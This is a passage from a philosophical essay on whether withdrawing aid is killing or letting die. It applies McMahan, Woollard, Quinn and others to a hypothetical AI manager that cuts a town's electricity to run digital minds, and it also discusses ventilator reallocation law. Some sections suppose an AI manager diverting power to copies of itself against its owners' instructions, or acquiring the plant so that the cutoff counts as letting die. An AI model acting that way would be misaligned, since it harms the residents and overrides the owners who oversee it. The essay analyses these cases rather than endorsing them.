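Other objections in the critique are weaker. It argues that if a provider who leaves his machine running lets the patient live, he can't also be letting the patient die when he removes it, because letting one thing happen must be an alternative to making something else happen. But a provider who leaves the machine on is still supplying treatment, which is more than letting the patient live. The critique also describes a man who lifts the fish he has bred out of his aquarium. McMahan accepts that the man lets them die, because he provided the water. The critique adds that if a fish from the sea has slipped in, the man must be killing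 that one. It is not obvious why, since the stray now lives in his water too. The case is more troubling without the stray. Fish bred in a tank have never lived without their owner's water, just as residents born in the town have never lived without the utility's power, and it is hard to believe that emptying the tank only lets the fish die.

A hanging poses a worse problem for McMahan's rule. Suppose an innocent man stands on a trapdoor with a noose around his neck, and a hangman pulls the lever. This seems to be a clear case of killing. But if the hangman owns the trapdoor, then he provided the barrier that keeps the man alive, and it continues to use the hangman's resources for as long as the man stands on it. The rule then seems to imply that the hangman merely lets the man die.

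McMahan could borrow an answer from Samuel Rickless, who argues that nothing threatened the man before the hangman moved the lever, so the hangman starts a fatal sequence instead of letting one continue. Winter threatens the residents more plainly than a fall threatens a man standing on a floor, so withdrawing the town's power would probably still count as letting die. A utility that had settled people in a place where nobody could survive without its power would be more like the hangman.

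### Giving one answer for every barrier

Quinn and Bennett avoid these difficulties by treating every active removal of a barrier as doing harm. Their view has the advantage of simplicity, since the victim dies because of something the agent did. It is least plausible in Impoverished Village and in a case from Rickless. In Rickless's case, a doctor has just connected a patient to a respirator when five more arrive who will die unless they can use it. The doctor disconnects the first patient to save the five. Most people would say the doctor lets the first patient die, and many would approve, though few approve of killing one patient to save five.

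The *Philosophical Books* critique accepts that the doctor causes the death, but denies that causing a death is in itself harder to justify than letting someone die. This makes its view consistent, but Quinn cannot use the same defence. He would have to either hold the doctor to the standard of justification required for killing or supply the amendments his account lacks for withdrawals of aid.

Rickless holds the opposite view, that removing a barrier to harm always counts as allowing the harm. This easily explains the cases of the doctor and the phone call, but he must also explain why the enemy who takes the net seems to be a killer. He thinks the enemy's malice distorts our judgement. In his view, a passer-by who moved the net from under one person to save five would merely allow the one to die.

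Woollard answers with a pair of cases. A private citizen moves a net from beneath a falling man because he needs it to save his wife from another burning building. The citizen seems to let the man die, and permissibly, if he owns the net himself, but to kill him if the net belongs to the falling man. He wants to save his wife in both cases, so malice can't explain the difference.

Woollard also imagines an owner with a poor reason, who moves his own net only to protect its expensive frame from the heat. She observes that many people would call this murder, and Kai Draper says of a very similar case that the agent is "quite clearly a murderer". Woollard still classes the act as allowing harm, and explains their reaction by a separate moral difference between action and inaction.

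*Abortion Ban Advocates and Rape Exception* reports a case like the town's, from the philosopher Greasley, in which a hospital attendant switches off every life-support machine on an intensive-care ward without moving the patients elsewhere. Greasley says this would surely be killing. McMahan can agree, because the attendant did not provide the machines and has no authority over them. But suppose the hospital's owner gave the order, having found a better use for the ward's electricity. McMahan's rule implies that the owner would only let the patients die, which is much harder to accept. The rule implies the same about the town's manager, so anyone who is sure that the owner kills the patients has a good reason to think the manager kills the residents.

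In *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2015) argues that removing an obstacle to harm is harder to justify than allowing harm, even if removing the obstacle is not the same as doing harm. He cites cases in which people act on a reasonable belief that an obstacle will stay in place. An example would be a resident who kept no stove or generator because the power had never failed.

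### A third kind of act

Several philosophers conclude that removing a barrier is neither doing harm nor merely allowing it. Matthew Hanser calls it preventing people from being saved. He thinks it is morally equivalent to allowing harm, other things being equal, but worse if the resources the victim needs don't belong to the agent. This makes the enemy's act worse, since the net was not his. For the town, Hanser's view has much the same moral implications as McMahan's, though he classifies the act differently.

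Hall (2008), in *Doing Harm, Allowing Harm, and Denying Resources*, argues that denying someone resources is morally distinct, whether or not we also class it as doing or allowing harm. Its moral status depends largely on who has a right to the resource, which is not true of drowning someone or failing to throw a rope. Hall thinks a society can decide how to distribute its resources, whereas a person's right not to be drowned does not depend on political institutions. Applied to the town, his view makes the diversion largely a matter of how a society can justly divide its electricity between humans and digital minds. That seems a sensible way to think about a power grid, but it would protect the residents only if the standard were a just distribution rather than the existing one, which the beneficiaries of the diversion might have set.

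In *Responding to Global Poverty*, Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call the third kind *enabling harm*. Woollard (2019) sets out their account in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*. Barry and Øverland ask whether the agent is relevant to the harm through something she did, and whether a complete causal process links that action to the harm. Someone who pushes a cart downhill into a man meets both conditions and does harm. Someone who fails to put a rock in front of a rolling cart meets neither and allows harm. Someone who takes away a rock that would have stopped the cart meets only the first, because no complete process runs from her through the cart to the man, so she enables harm.

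A complete process can begin without a push. If the rock is wedged under the wheel of a parked cart, removing the rock releases energy stored in the cart, and Barry and Øverland count that as doing harm. A trapdoor seems to work the same way, so their account can explain the gallows better than McMahan's rule.

In the town, the manager's command stops a current and the cold then causes the harm, which looks like enabling. Barry and Øverland think that an agent must accept a greater sacrifice to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, but a smaller one than to avoid doing it. They base this on "giving rise to cost", their term for when a person's location, movements or agency results in harm to someone. Doers and enablers normally give rise to cost and allowers don't, but doers have more control than enablers over whether they do.

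Who benefits also matters. *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, by Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, suggests that enabling resembles allowing when an agent shifts a harm from one group of people to another, but is harder to justify than allowing when the agent shifts a harm from itself to others. If so, a manager that diverted the power to save digital minds with no connection to itself would have a better case than one that diverted it to run more copies of itself.

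Woollard objects that explaining causal processes in terms of energy is too narrow. Pronouncing a couple married, transferring money online and passing a law can all belong to an unbroken sequence, though none of them works by transferring energy to anyone. This matters in an AI-run economy, where a decision to stop supplying people might be no more than a changed entry in an allocation table. She proposes the term *intact sequence* instead. Since removing the victim's own barrier is part of such a sequence on her account, only some removals of barriers count as enabling, which she treats as a form of allowing. Ownership also matters to her view of unfavourable trade agreements, which depends largely on whether poor people have a claim to the protections that richer countries bargain away.

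As Woollard says, the disagreement is partly about the word "allow", but the two sides also differ over what people may do. Suppose someone moves a rock to save his own limb from a runaway cart, and this clears the way for another cart to kill an innocent person. Barry and Øverland think this is plainly wrong, but Woollard does not. If she is right, a provider may have considerable freedom to protect itself by removing a barrier, though saving a limb is a much better reason than increasing output.

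McMahan doubted that any of these distinctions could matter so much. On the last page of his article, in a passage reprinted in the online collection *doing and allowing*, he considers a choice between killing one person to save two and letting the two die. He finds it hard to believe that how someone acts on one occasion could matter more than all the extra life that would be lost. This doubt has more force in the town, where far more lives depend on the choice. Quinn's defenders can reply with his point that people must have a say over their own lives, but that reply is stronger when someone attacks a person's body than when someone withdraws a machine that belongs to somebody else.

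### How people classify these cases

Philosophers rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, so experimenters have asked people outside philosophy what they think. Barry, Lindauer and Øverland ran three online experiments, each with 240 people in the United States. They wrote four short stories about a man called John, a cart and an injured man called Tom. John pushes the cart in one story, fails to stop it in another, puts down a rock that blocks Tom's escape in a third, and removes a rock that would have stopped the cart in the fourth.

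Each story had one version in which John knew that Tom would be hurt and could easily have prevented it, and another in which he didn't know and couldn't have been expected to. Each participant read one of the eight versions, so 30 people judged each. The first group had to choose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm", the second could also choose "enabling harm", and the third rated from 1 to 7 whether John should compensate Tom.

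| What John does | Two choices: doing | Three choices: doing | Three choices: allowing | Three choices: enabling | Should compensate (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cart, knowingly | 83% | 80% | 7% | 13% | 6.17 |
| Pushes the cart, unknowingly | 57% | 33% | 13% | 53% | 4.87 |
| Doesn't stop the cart, knowingly | 10% | 3% | 77% | 20% | 4.27 |
| Doesn't stop the cart, unknowingly | 7% | 3% | 80% | 17% | 2.63 |
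| Blocks Tom's escape, knowingly | 60% | 33% | 13% | 53% | 6.00 |
| Blocks Tom's escape, unknowingly | 40% | 7% | 17% | 77% | 2.60 |
| Removes the rock, knowingly | 63% | 33% | 30% | 37% | 5.87 |
| Removes the rock, unknowingly | 20% | 13% | 23% | 63% | 2.50 |

Barry and colleagues take the results as evidence that enabling is a distinct category, and the compensation ratings fit this well. People judged a man who knowingly removed the rock almost as severely as one who pushed the cart, but treated a man who removed it unknowingly like one who failed to stop the cart.

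The labels are weaker evidence. When John knowingly removed the rock, 11 people chose "enabling", ten "doing" and nine "allowing". More than half of those who read that he unknowingly pushed the cart also called it enabling, although every philosopher in the debate counts the push as doing harm. Some participants may have used "enabling" for any harm that a person contributed to without deserving much blame. The stories also left out who owned the rock, which Woollard thinks is decisive.

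On most philosophical accounts, John's knowledge should make no difference to whether he did harm, yet it made a large difference to the answers. Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong had already found in 2008 that people are more likely to describe behaviour as doing harm, and less likely to describe it as allowing harm, if they think it morally bad. To look for the same effect in medicine, David Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues asked 184 medical students and professionals and 122 laypeople to describe what doctors did in end-of-life scenarios (*How do people use 'killing', 'letting die' and related bioethical concepts?*, 2020). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they concluded that moral considerations determine whether people see the doctor as doing or allowing. Three of the researchers, Hannikainen, Monasterio-Astobiza and Rodríguez-Arias, contrast two ways of using "killing"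 and "letting die". In the first, the difference is between acting and not acting. In the second, a doctor kills a patient if the death results from a breach of medical duty.

If people use "killing" in the second way, calling the town diversion "killing" may only express a belief that it is wrong, so we could not use the label as evidence that it is wrong. Neither version of the cart stories fits the manager, who knows that the residents will die but can save them only by giving up a million digital lives.

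### Taking a ventilator from one patient for another

Hospitals face a real form of the problem when they have too few ventilators. One patient is on a ventilator when another arrives who is more likely to survive with it, and both will die without one. If the hospital moves the ventilator, the first patient loses treatment that is already working, much as the town would lose its power to the digital minds.

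Bioethicists have argued for decades over whether withdrawing treatment differs morally from withholding it. *On the ethics of withholding and withdrawing medical treatment* gives one reason for thinking that ventilators are special. Stopping chemotherapy need not affect a patient's life at once, but turning off a ventilator brings on the death of someone who can't breathe unaided, so the doctor can look like the decisive cause of the death. *The withholding/withdrawing distinction in the end-of-life debate*, however, cites Rachels's example of the two cousins to show that a difference in causation need not be a moral difference.

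In a 1993 English case, the Law Lords authorised doctors to remove the feeding tube of Tony Bland, who was in a persistent vegetative state. They regarded this as letting him die. The *Philosophical Books* critique argues that the doctors caused his death by removing the tube, whereas they would have let him die if they had simply not replaced a bag of food when it ran out.

According to *The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions*, the physician and philosopher Daniel Sulmasy reserves "killing" for an act that introduces a new lethal condition and aims at death. He counts removing treatment that was holding back an existing condition as allowing to die, which is permissible if the doctor means only to end a treatment that is too burdensome. To find out what the doctor intends, Sulmasy suggests asking how she would feel if the patient survived. A doctor who moved a ventilator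 would presumably be delighted, and the utility's manager would lose nothing if the residents somehow lived, so neither aims at death. But neither is relieving anyone of a burden, so Sulmasy's permission does not obviously cover them. The article itself rejects his terms because it regards withdrawing life support as an action that causes death.

Most of this debate concerns patients who don't want the treatment or can't benefit from it. A survey of the Croatian public, *Attitudes about withholding or withdrawing life-prolonging treatment, euthanasia, assisted suicide*, suggests that patients' wishes make a large difference to people's views. Of about 1,200 people, 55.1% disagreed with withholding treatment from dying patients in unbearable suffering, and 65.4% disagreed with withdrawing it. When the statements added that the patients wished to die, the figures fell to 36.2% and 37.0%, almost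 eliminating the gap between withholding and withdrawing. The patient who loses a ventilator to someone else usually hasn't expressed a wish to die, and neither have the residents of the town. So even if everyone agreed that doctors may withdraw unwanted treatment, that would not settle either case.

Germany wrote the distinction between withholding and withdrawing treatment into law. In 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the legislature had to protect disabled people when intensive care was scarce. Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act, as the Library of Congress's *Germany* (2025) describes. The section applied when an infectious disease had at least partly caused the shortage. Hospitals could allocate treatment only by a patient's current and short-term chance of survival, without regard to disability, age or frailty. Once a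 patient had a place in intensive care, the law forbade doctors to give it to anyone else.

Some doctors objected strongly to that last rule, which Germans call the ban on *ex-post triage*. The medical association of Bremen had opposed it since November 2022 because it feared the rule would severely limit what doctors could do, according to Ärztekammer Bremen's *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025). Two emergency and intensive-care doctors from Bremerhaven were among those who took the law to court. The rule's drawback was that a patient with little hope could keep a machine that would have saved someone who arrived an hour later.

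In an order dated 23 September 2025, the court declared section 5c void from the beginning, with two of the eight judges dissenting. It held that the law restricted doctors' freedom to practise their profession and that the federal parliament had no power to pass it. Because those grounds settled the case, the court did not rule on whether the law's content was also unconstitutional. The ruling is therefore poor evidence about whether taking a ventilator from a patient is killing. The German Disability Council stressed that the judges had not found the ban on reallocation wrong in substance, and called for urgent action. The individual German states may still pass similar rules.

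The German rule comes close to McMahan's third test taken alone. It depended on whether a patient was already receiving the treatment, not on who owned the machine or what else it could do. A similar law for electricity would forbid the utility to cut off the town, without anyone having to decide first whether that was killing or letting die. But the law would protect whoever already had the power. If digital minds were running on the 20 megawatts before the town needed them, the digital minds would keep the power and the people would go without it.

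## Who is the provider in an AI-run economy

Under McMahan's rule, only the provider of aid, or someone acting for the provider, can withdraw it without killing. To apply the rule to the town, we have to know who provides its electricity. The provider is usually obvious at a fire or in a hospital, but is harder to identify in an AI-run economy, where a company might own the power plant, an AI system might run it, people who retired long ago might have paid for it, and thousands of other systems might deliver its fuel and spare parts.

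In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), McMahan argues that a person can be a provider of aid without meaning to be, and even without knowing it. He imagines that the prow of his boat is gently pushing an unconscious man towards the shore. If he noticed this and dropped anchor to fish, he would be letting the man die. McMahan also counts a person's actions and political power among his resources, along with his possessions and money. He admits that this leaves many cases in which it is unclear whether someone lets another person die.

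### Owners, operators and builders

The legal owner of the plant is the strongest candidate. The boat example suggests that the owner doesn't have to know about the town, so even a pension fund with thousands of other investments could be the provider. If the AI manager diverts the power on the fund's instructions, McMahan's view implies that both let the residents die.

McMahan argues for this with Judith Jarvis Thomson's example of a woman who wakes up to find that strangers have connected her to a violinist with failing kidneys. He thinks that if she disconnects herself, she only lets the violinist die. If she can't reach the switch and asks a doctor to flip it, McMahan thinks it would be arbitrary to say that the doctor kills the violinist, when the woman would only have let him die by flipping it herself. He concludes that a person can withdraw aid that someone else is providing without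 killing, as long as that person acts as the provider's agent and not in a private capacity.

The AI system that runs the plant is a less obvious candidate. If actions count as resources, the system provides the work of running the plant. But this would at most entitle it to stop working. An engineer who walks out of a power station withdraws only his own labour, but if he reroutes the electricity to a friend's factory, he is using turbines and fuel that were never his. An AI system that diverts the town's power does the same. It is also doubtful that the system's work belongs to it while it is somebody's property.

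The people who built the plant have a weaker claim, as another of McMahan's examples shows. An earthquake cracks a pipe at a factory, and a worker seals it before any poison escapes. Years later he removes the seal, and the poison kills someone. McMahan thinks the worker kills that person, even though he provided the seal, because he was no longer providing anything when he removed it. A construction firm that built the plant and sold it is in much the same position. If the manager diverted the power because the builders wanted it to, it would be killing the residents on behalf of people who had stopped helping them. The same goes for investors who have sold their shares, though someone who still pays for the fuel is still contributing. If the residents paid for the plant, they might have their own claim to its power.

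### A manager that acts for itself

Suppose humans own the plant and have told the AI manager running it to keep the town supplied, but the manager diverts the power to run copies of itself. A hospital employee might have the job of switching off ventilators when doctors decide to end treatment. If he instead switches one off because he stands to inherit the patient's house, he isn't acting in that role, so McMahan's allowance doesn't cover him and he kills the patient. By the same reasoning, the manager kills the residents, although it would only have let them die if it had sent the same command on the owners' orders.

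*McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, a critique in *Philosophical Books*, casts doubt on this sort of result. It argues that, in one real sense, a person who removes aid does the same thing whatever his relation to the provider. That is true of the command, which is the same whether the owners or their manager gives it. But there is a difference between owners who stop helping the town and owners who are still trying to help when their manager prevents them.

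Owners may give an AI manager vague instructions. Suppose they tell it to send electricity wherever it is most valuable, and it concludes that this means sending it to digital minds. It isn't clear whether the manager is then carrying out the owners' wishes or replacing them with its own.

Employment law deals with a similar problem. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment. An act falls outside that scope when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. By this standard, an AI manager that misjudged what the owners valued would still be acting for them, but one that pursued a goal it had picked up in training would not. The standard is only a rough guide, because an AI system is not an employee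 and the law is mainly meant to settle who should pay. It also depends on what the manager intended, which may be hard to establish.

It would be harder still to say who was acting for whom if the manager proposed the diversion and the owners approved it. A dispute between Frances Kamm and McMahan shows why. Kamm discusses Bernard Williams's story of Jim, a traveller who comes across an army captain about to execute twenty prisoners. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. Kamm thinks Jim's responsibility depends on who initiated the lethal plot. If Jim accepts the captain's offer, all the responsibility for the death passes to the captain. If Jim instead learned of the captain's intentions from a brain scanner and shot a prisoner unasked, some of it would stay with Jim.

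McMahan (2010), in *Responsibility, Permissibility, and Vicarious Agency*, replies with cases that fall between the two. In one, the captain makes the offer only after overhearing Jim muttering about whether to shoot. Kamm gives no principle for deciding who initiated that plot. Such cases would be routine at an automated utility, because its owners would mostly choose among plans the manager had drawn up. McMahan's reply also creates a problem for his own allowance. If the owners had never thought of cutting off the town until the manager suggested it, it is hard to say that the manager was merely implementing their will.

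If the owners would be wrong to cut off the town, instructing an AI system to do it would not make the diversion permissible. Kamm thinks a lawyer who evicts a poor tenant for a landlord can act permissibly even if the landlord is wrong to want the eviction. McMahan disagrees. The landlord may have a right not to be stopped, which he can pass on to his lawyer, but he has no moral permission to evict the tenant, so he has none to pass on. The lawyer could also resign. The same reasoning applies to an AI system acting for the owners.

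### An AI system that owns the plant

Now suppose the AI manager built the plant with its own earnings and owns it. The manager is then both the provider and the remover, so McMahan's rule implies that it lets the residents die. It would not matter whether the manager wanted the power for copies of itself or for strangers. Under this rule, an AI system could avoid counting as a killer by acquiring the things people depend on before withdrawing them.

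In late 2026, no legal system appears to let an AI system own property in its own name. The US states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, which rules out ownership because only a legal person can hold title. Most other places have no specific ban, but no law there makes an AI system a legal person either. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, but the European Union never created one.

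An AI system might be able to control property through a company without legally owning it. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law on limited liability companies would allow software to control a company with no human members. The company would own the plant, and the AI system would decide what the company did. Other lawyers dispute his reading of the statutes. If he is right, an AI system could have an owner's power long before any legislature allowed it to own property.

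The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want legislatures to go further. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they propose giving some advanced AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue people who wrong them. Their main aim is to protect humans. If an AI system's goals conflict with ours and we can shut it down whenever we like, each side has a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade would give both sides something to lose from a conflict.

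Their proposal would make it much easier for an AI system to count as the provider. The residents could protect themselves with a long contract, but only while they had something the AI system wanted in return. Once the contract ended, disconnecting them would count as letting die under McMahan's rule. The reform is meant to give AI systems less reason to attack people, but it would also let them take away more without it counting as killing. This is a reason to settle the terms of essential supplies before granting the rights, though not a decisive objection to the proposal, since being attacked may be the greater danger.

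### A successor that stops the supply

AI developers regularly replace one model with another, so the system that cuts off the town may not be the one that first supplied it. In *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan discusses two doctors who work in shifts. The first connects a patient to a life-support machine, and the second later disconnects her. McMahan thinks the second doctor lets the patient die, because both act as the physician in charge of the case. He thinks the same is true if the first doctor dies unexpectedly and a colleague takes over.

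A new model that takes over managing the town's supply could be in the second doctor's position. But McMahan assumes that the first doctor would also have let the patient die if he had disconnected her for the same reason. A successor that diverts resources therefore lets people die only if its predecessor would have been letting them die by doing the same. If the old model ran the plant for human owners and would have killed the residents by diverting the power to its own copies, the new model would kill them by doing the same.

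The allowance also depends on the role staying the same. Suppose the old model was responsible for supplying the town, while the new one controls the same switches but is responsible for getting the most value from all the electricity in the region. The new model has a different role. If we describe the role as loosely as "the system in charge of the power", almost any successor will seem to continue its predecessor's role. An army that seized a hospital could then appoint its own physician in charge and claim to be withdrawing the hospital's aid.

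McMahan's argument rests on roles, so it doesn't matter how similar the two models are. A very different system could be a successor in his sense if the owners properly appointed it, but an exact copy of the old model that took over the controls without authority would be like the enemy who sneaks into the ward.

### The whole economy as one provider

McMahan also allows a team to count as the provider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this is why it doesn't matter whether the firefighter who moves the net is the one who set it up. An AI-run economy might be a very large team. The manager depends on other systems for fuel, repairs and software, and those systems depend on the manager for electricity, so perhaps the provider is all of them together.

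If the whole economy counts as the provider, cutting off aid would hardly ever count as killing under the rule, because any system in the economy that cut off the town would be part of the provider, even one that broke into the manager's controls. This stretches the allowance for teams too far. A patient's enemy doesn't join the hospital's team by paying the taxes that fund it. The firefighters are a team because they share a task and answer to someone who can direct it. Systems that merely trade with one another may have neither a shared task nor a shared director, though an economy run by a single planning system might have both.

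A state is a better model for such an economy than a fire crew. In *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, Adam Hosein argues that police officers and firefighters act on behalf of the government, or perhaps of all the citizens. When a public executioner puts someone to death, we say the state has killed that person. Hosein thinks the distinction between doing and allowing harm also binds the state, so an officer on duty may not run over one person to save five. If we treat the economy as a single agent, we could therefore describe it as killing people as well as withdrawing its aid.

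Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule deny that the distinction between killing and letting die matters for states. They argue that a state always chooses between packages of policies, so a state that rejects the death penalty, knowing it would prevent murders, is as involved in those murders as it would be in an execution. A planner that allocated all of a region's electricity could make a similar argument. Any plan would leave someone without power, so the planner could claim that it only chooses between allocations and never withdraws anything.

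Hosein replies that both packages involve government activity, but only one involves the state doing harm to people. This is a good answer about executions but less helpful for the town, where the dispute is over whether the planner harms the residents by cutting off the power or only fails to help them. He adds that a state's special responsibilities give its officials extra reason both to help citizens and to avoid harming them. A planner with sole control of the electricity would presumably have both reasons too, so it would need a stronger justification for cutting off the town in either case.

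### Letting the reallocation run

An AI manager might schedule the diversion for midnight and notify the humans who can cancel it. If they do nothing and the residents die, Warren Quinn's account of doing harm can support the judgement that the humans did more than let it happen, even if it seems that the AI system killed the residents.

Quinn describes a passenger on a train that is taking him to rescue five people. The passenger sees someone trapped on the track ahead. He could pull a cord to stop the train, but freeing that person would make him too late to save the five. Quinn thinks that if the passenger lets the train continue because he wants to reach the five, he kills the person on the track. The train is under his control and he intends it to keep going, so its action counts as his own contribution to the death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Quinn would instead say that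 the passenger lets the person die if he had some other reason for not stopping the train and wouldn't have minded if somebody else had stopped it.

The owners of the utility are like the first passenger if they leave the midnight schedule in place because the data centre pays more. They want the power to go there, so on Quinn's view they kill the residents even though they take no action. An engineer who could also cancel the schedule but is busy restoring power to a hospital may only let the residents die, because she has no use for the diversion and would be relieved if a colleague stopped it. Therefore, if two directors ignored the same notification and only one of them wanted the revenue, only that director would be a killer.

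The directors' intentions may not settle whether they do harm or merely allow it. Woollard argues in *The New Trolley Problem* (2023) that control and intention are neither sufficient nor necessary for doing harm through an object. In one of her cases, she sees a log rolling towards her enemy. She could easily stop it with a stone, but she wants him hurt, so she does nothing. She has control and a malicious intention, yet she seems only to allow the harm. In her second case, a driver is too frightened to swerve as his car skids towards a pedestrian. He doesn't intend the car to continue, but he still seems to do harm, because we treat the car as an extension of his body.

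Woollard's second case seems a better guide to the utility than Quinn's train. The owners put the manager in charge of the plant and profit from what it does, so it would be odd if they could avoid being killers by never reading its messages. But Woollard points out that nobody is related to a driverless car in quite the way a driver is to an ordinary one. We may need new conventions to decide who counts as doing what a machine does, and the owners, designers and users of an AI manager would all be candidates. She also discusses Sven Nyholm's suggestion that we should see a machine as acting under human supervision if humans can still adjust its settings and switch it off. This would give the people who kept the power to cancel the diversion a large share of the responsibility for it. They might then be tempted to give up that power, which is a reason to hold them responsible for giving it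 up.

### Which reasons apply to machines

A machine doesn't have to be a moral agent to kill someone, since earthquakes and predators kill people too, as the *Philosophical Books* critique points out. But an earthquake doesn't violate anyone's rights, and some philosophers think autonomous machines are more like earthquakes than like human killers. Woollard cites Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves, who argue that machines can't act for reasons because they lack the consciousness that beliefs and desires require. But Christian List thinks a machine could be a moral agent in the way a company can. The general difficulty, which Eggert (2023) describes in *Autonomised harming*, is that we judge whether harming someone is permissible by considering rights and duties, and on her view artificial agents have neither.

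According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Kamm held in 2020 that reasons based on the victim's moral status carry over to machines, while reasons based on the agent's own point of view may not. Quinn's argument that people must have a say over their own bodies concerns the victim, so it seems to apply whether the threat comes from a human or from software. Samuel Scheffler's defence of the distinction may not carry over, because it starts from what is involved in seeing oneself as an agent responsible for what one does.

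If Kamm is right, the residents keep their protection against being killed, but the AI manager may lose the permission to let them die. In that case, even if the manager is the provider and so only lets the residents die, this would excuse the diversion much less than it would for a human, who can say that helping would take over her body or her life.

Woollard reaches a similar conclusion about driverless cars. In one of her cases, a car is taking a passenger to hospital down a narrow road where a pedestrian is trapped. The passenger will die if the car stops, and the pedestrian will die if it doesn't. She thinks the car must stop, just as a human driver must, so some constraint against doing harm has to cover machines. She thinks we could legitimately extend our current practice to apply this constraint, either by treating a human as acting through the car or by agreeing to treat the car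 as an agent.

Permission to allow harm is a different matter. Geoff Keeling describes a driverless car that could save a crowd from a skidding motorcyclist by accelerating into him, which would kill him. Keeling thinks requiring this would be too demanding. Woollard leaves open whether killing the motorcyclist would be permissible, but asks who would find the requirement demanding if the car were empty. The car's body doesn't belong to it the way ours belong to us. Its programmers have to program some response anyway, and programming it to intervene need not take more effort than programming it not to. The owner might lose a car, but people have much weaker permission to withhold their property than their bodies, and a society can set conditions for allowing such machines on the road.

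A society could attach similar conditions to letting an AI system run a power grid. The designers must decide what the system will do when someone offers a better use for a town's electricity. A rule that it must keep supplying the town would cost the owners revenue, but it wouldn't require anyone to let the residents use his body. Such a rule seems a more promising way to protect the residents than trying to prove that the system isn't the provider.

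The argument would be weaker if the manager were itself a digital mind. Woollard relies on List's view that machines, because they lack consciousness, have rights only where this serves beings who matter for their own sake. A conscious manager might have a life of its own that the duty to supply the town could take over. Any other digital minds already running on the plant's power would be more like passengers in the car. Woollard thinks making a car with passengers block a crash raises a different problem, because the passengers need protection from being put in danger when others use the car they are in. Digital minds that nobody had yet started would have no such protection, because they would not be in the car.

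## When a supply belongs to the people who receive it

In two cases from *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a man moves a net to save his wife, and a stranger dies as a result. The man lets the stranger die if the net is his own, but kills him if the net is the stranger's. If that is right, we need to know whose electricity the manager cut off to tell whether it kills the town's residents.

### What makes a supply the recipient's own

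Woollard says that a thing belongs to someone when it is there for his use because of some connection to him other than need. He then has a privileged say over what happens to it for the time being, even if he can't sell it and must eventually give it back. Blair (2015) sets out the conditions more fully in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of her book. Removing a barrier counts as doing harm if the barrier belongs to the victim, if it belongs to a third party who has legitimately authorised it to protect the victim, or if the victim has some other claim to it that doesn't rest on need. The second condition explains why an enemy who takes the firefighter's net kills the jumper, even though the jumper never owned the net.

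The simplest reason to say that a supply belongs to the people who receive it is that they have legal title to it, as the residents would if they owned the power plant through a cooperative. But legal title is only a rough guide to what belongs to someone in the moral sense. Bob's rented car counts as his even though he has no title to it, and a swindler may have full legal title to a flat that morally belongs to someone else.

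Gifts are harder, because a provider may give away a thing or only the use of it. Liu, in *A Robust Defence of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, argues that whether withdrawing aid kills or lets die depends on who has authority over the aid. Someone who willingly sets up protection that needs nothing more from him has usually handed over that authority too. But in one of Liu's examples, a man stuck on a mountain in a storm lends his friend his fur coat. The owner takes it back when it becomes so cold that he will freeze without it, and his friend dies. The coat was already keeping the friend warm and needed no further effort from its owner. Liu still thinks the owner only lets his friend die, because he never gave the coat away.

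In a similar case from Woollard, a donor's savings sit in an account that pays its interest to a poor village every month, and the villagers have fed themselves on this income for over a year. Woollard thinks that if he withdraws the money, he only lets them die as long as the money is his, but he would be doing them harm if it were theirs. By the same reasoning, a utility that sends a town free electricity every month has given away only the electricity it has already sent, unless it also signs over the plant and, with it, the future supply.

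Residents who have paid in advance for a year's electricity have a claim to it that doesn't depend on how badly they need it. They own no part of the plant, but under the conditions Blair describes, cutting them off after six months would be killing them. Declining to renew the contract at the end of the year would be letting them die, though they would be just as cold. If the utility had promised to run the plant rather than to supply a set amount of electricity, a manager that stopped working might be more like a hired lifeguard who stays in his chair. The lifeguard breaks his contract, but he still lets the swimmer drown rather than killing him.

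People who paid for the plant through their taxes may feel that it is partly theirs. Whether they are right depends on what they were promised in return, since buying bread for thirty years doesn't give a customer a share of the bakery. Claims based on past contribution would also protect too few people, because the retired engineer who helped build the plant might have one, but a child born last year would not.

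In common-law countries, someone who openly uses another person's land for many years can acquire a right to go on using it, but usually only if they did so without permission. By analogy, a town that had openly tapped the utility's line for twenty years without permission might have a better claim than a town the utility had chosen to supply.

A long-established supply may also matter because people presuppose it. According to Blair, Woollard's book also counts an absence as part of a harmful sequence if we normally presuppose that the missing thing is there. Someone who sucks all the oxygen out of a house kills the person inside, even if nobody owned the air. Electricity that has never failed may seem like air in this respect.

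Blair objects that whether an act is a killing would then depend on how common such acts are. If oxygen-consuming bombs had fallen on a warzone for years, a lack of oxygen there would no longer be surprising, so someone who set off another bomb would merely allow people to suffocate. Similarly, the first manager to cut off a town's power would kill its residents, but once everyone expected such cuts, later managers would only let people die. So the residents' claim to the power needs a better basis than what is normal. Whether relying on a supply gives people a claim to it is a separate question.

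### Why Woollard leaves out need

The residents' strongest claim to the power is that they will die without it, but on Woollard's account, needing something doesn't make it yours. Blair quotes her remark that a car isn't really hers "if I have to check whether anyone needs it more than me" before driving it to work. Letting need determine ownership would also erase the distinction she is trying to explain, between killing and letting die. Suppose Bob's parked car is shielding Victor from a boulder. If Victor's need made the car his, Bob would kill him by driving it away, no matter which of them had bought it.

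Need still matters on her view, but only at a later stage, when we ask whether the utility may let the residents die.

In the *First Treatise of Government*, John Locke wrote that a person with no other means of survival has a title to enough of another's plenty to keep him from extreme want. On that view, the residents' share of the power would already be theirs, and a manager that cut it off would be killing them rather than letting them die.

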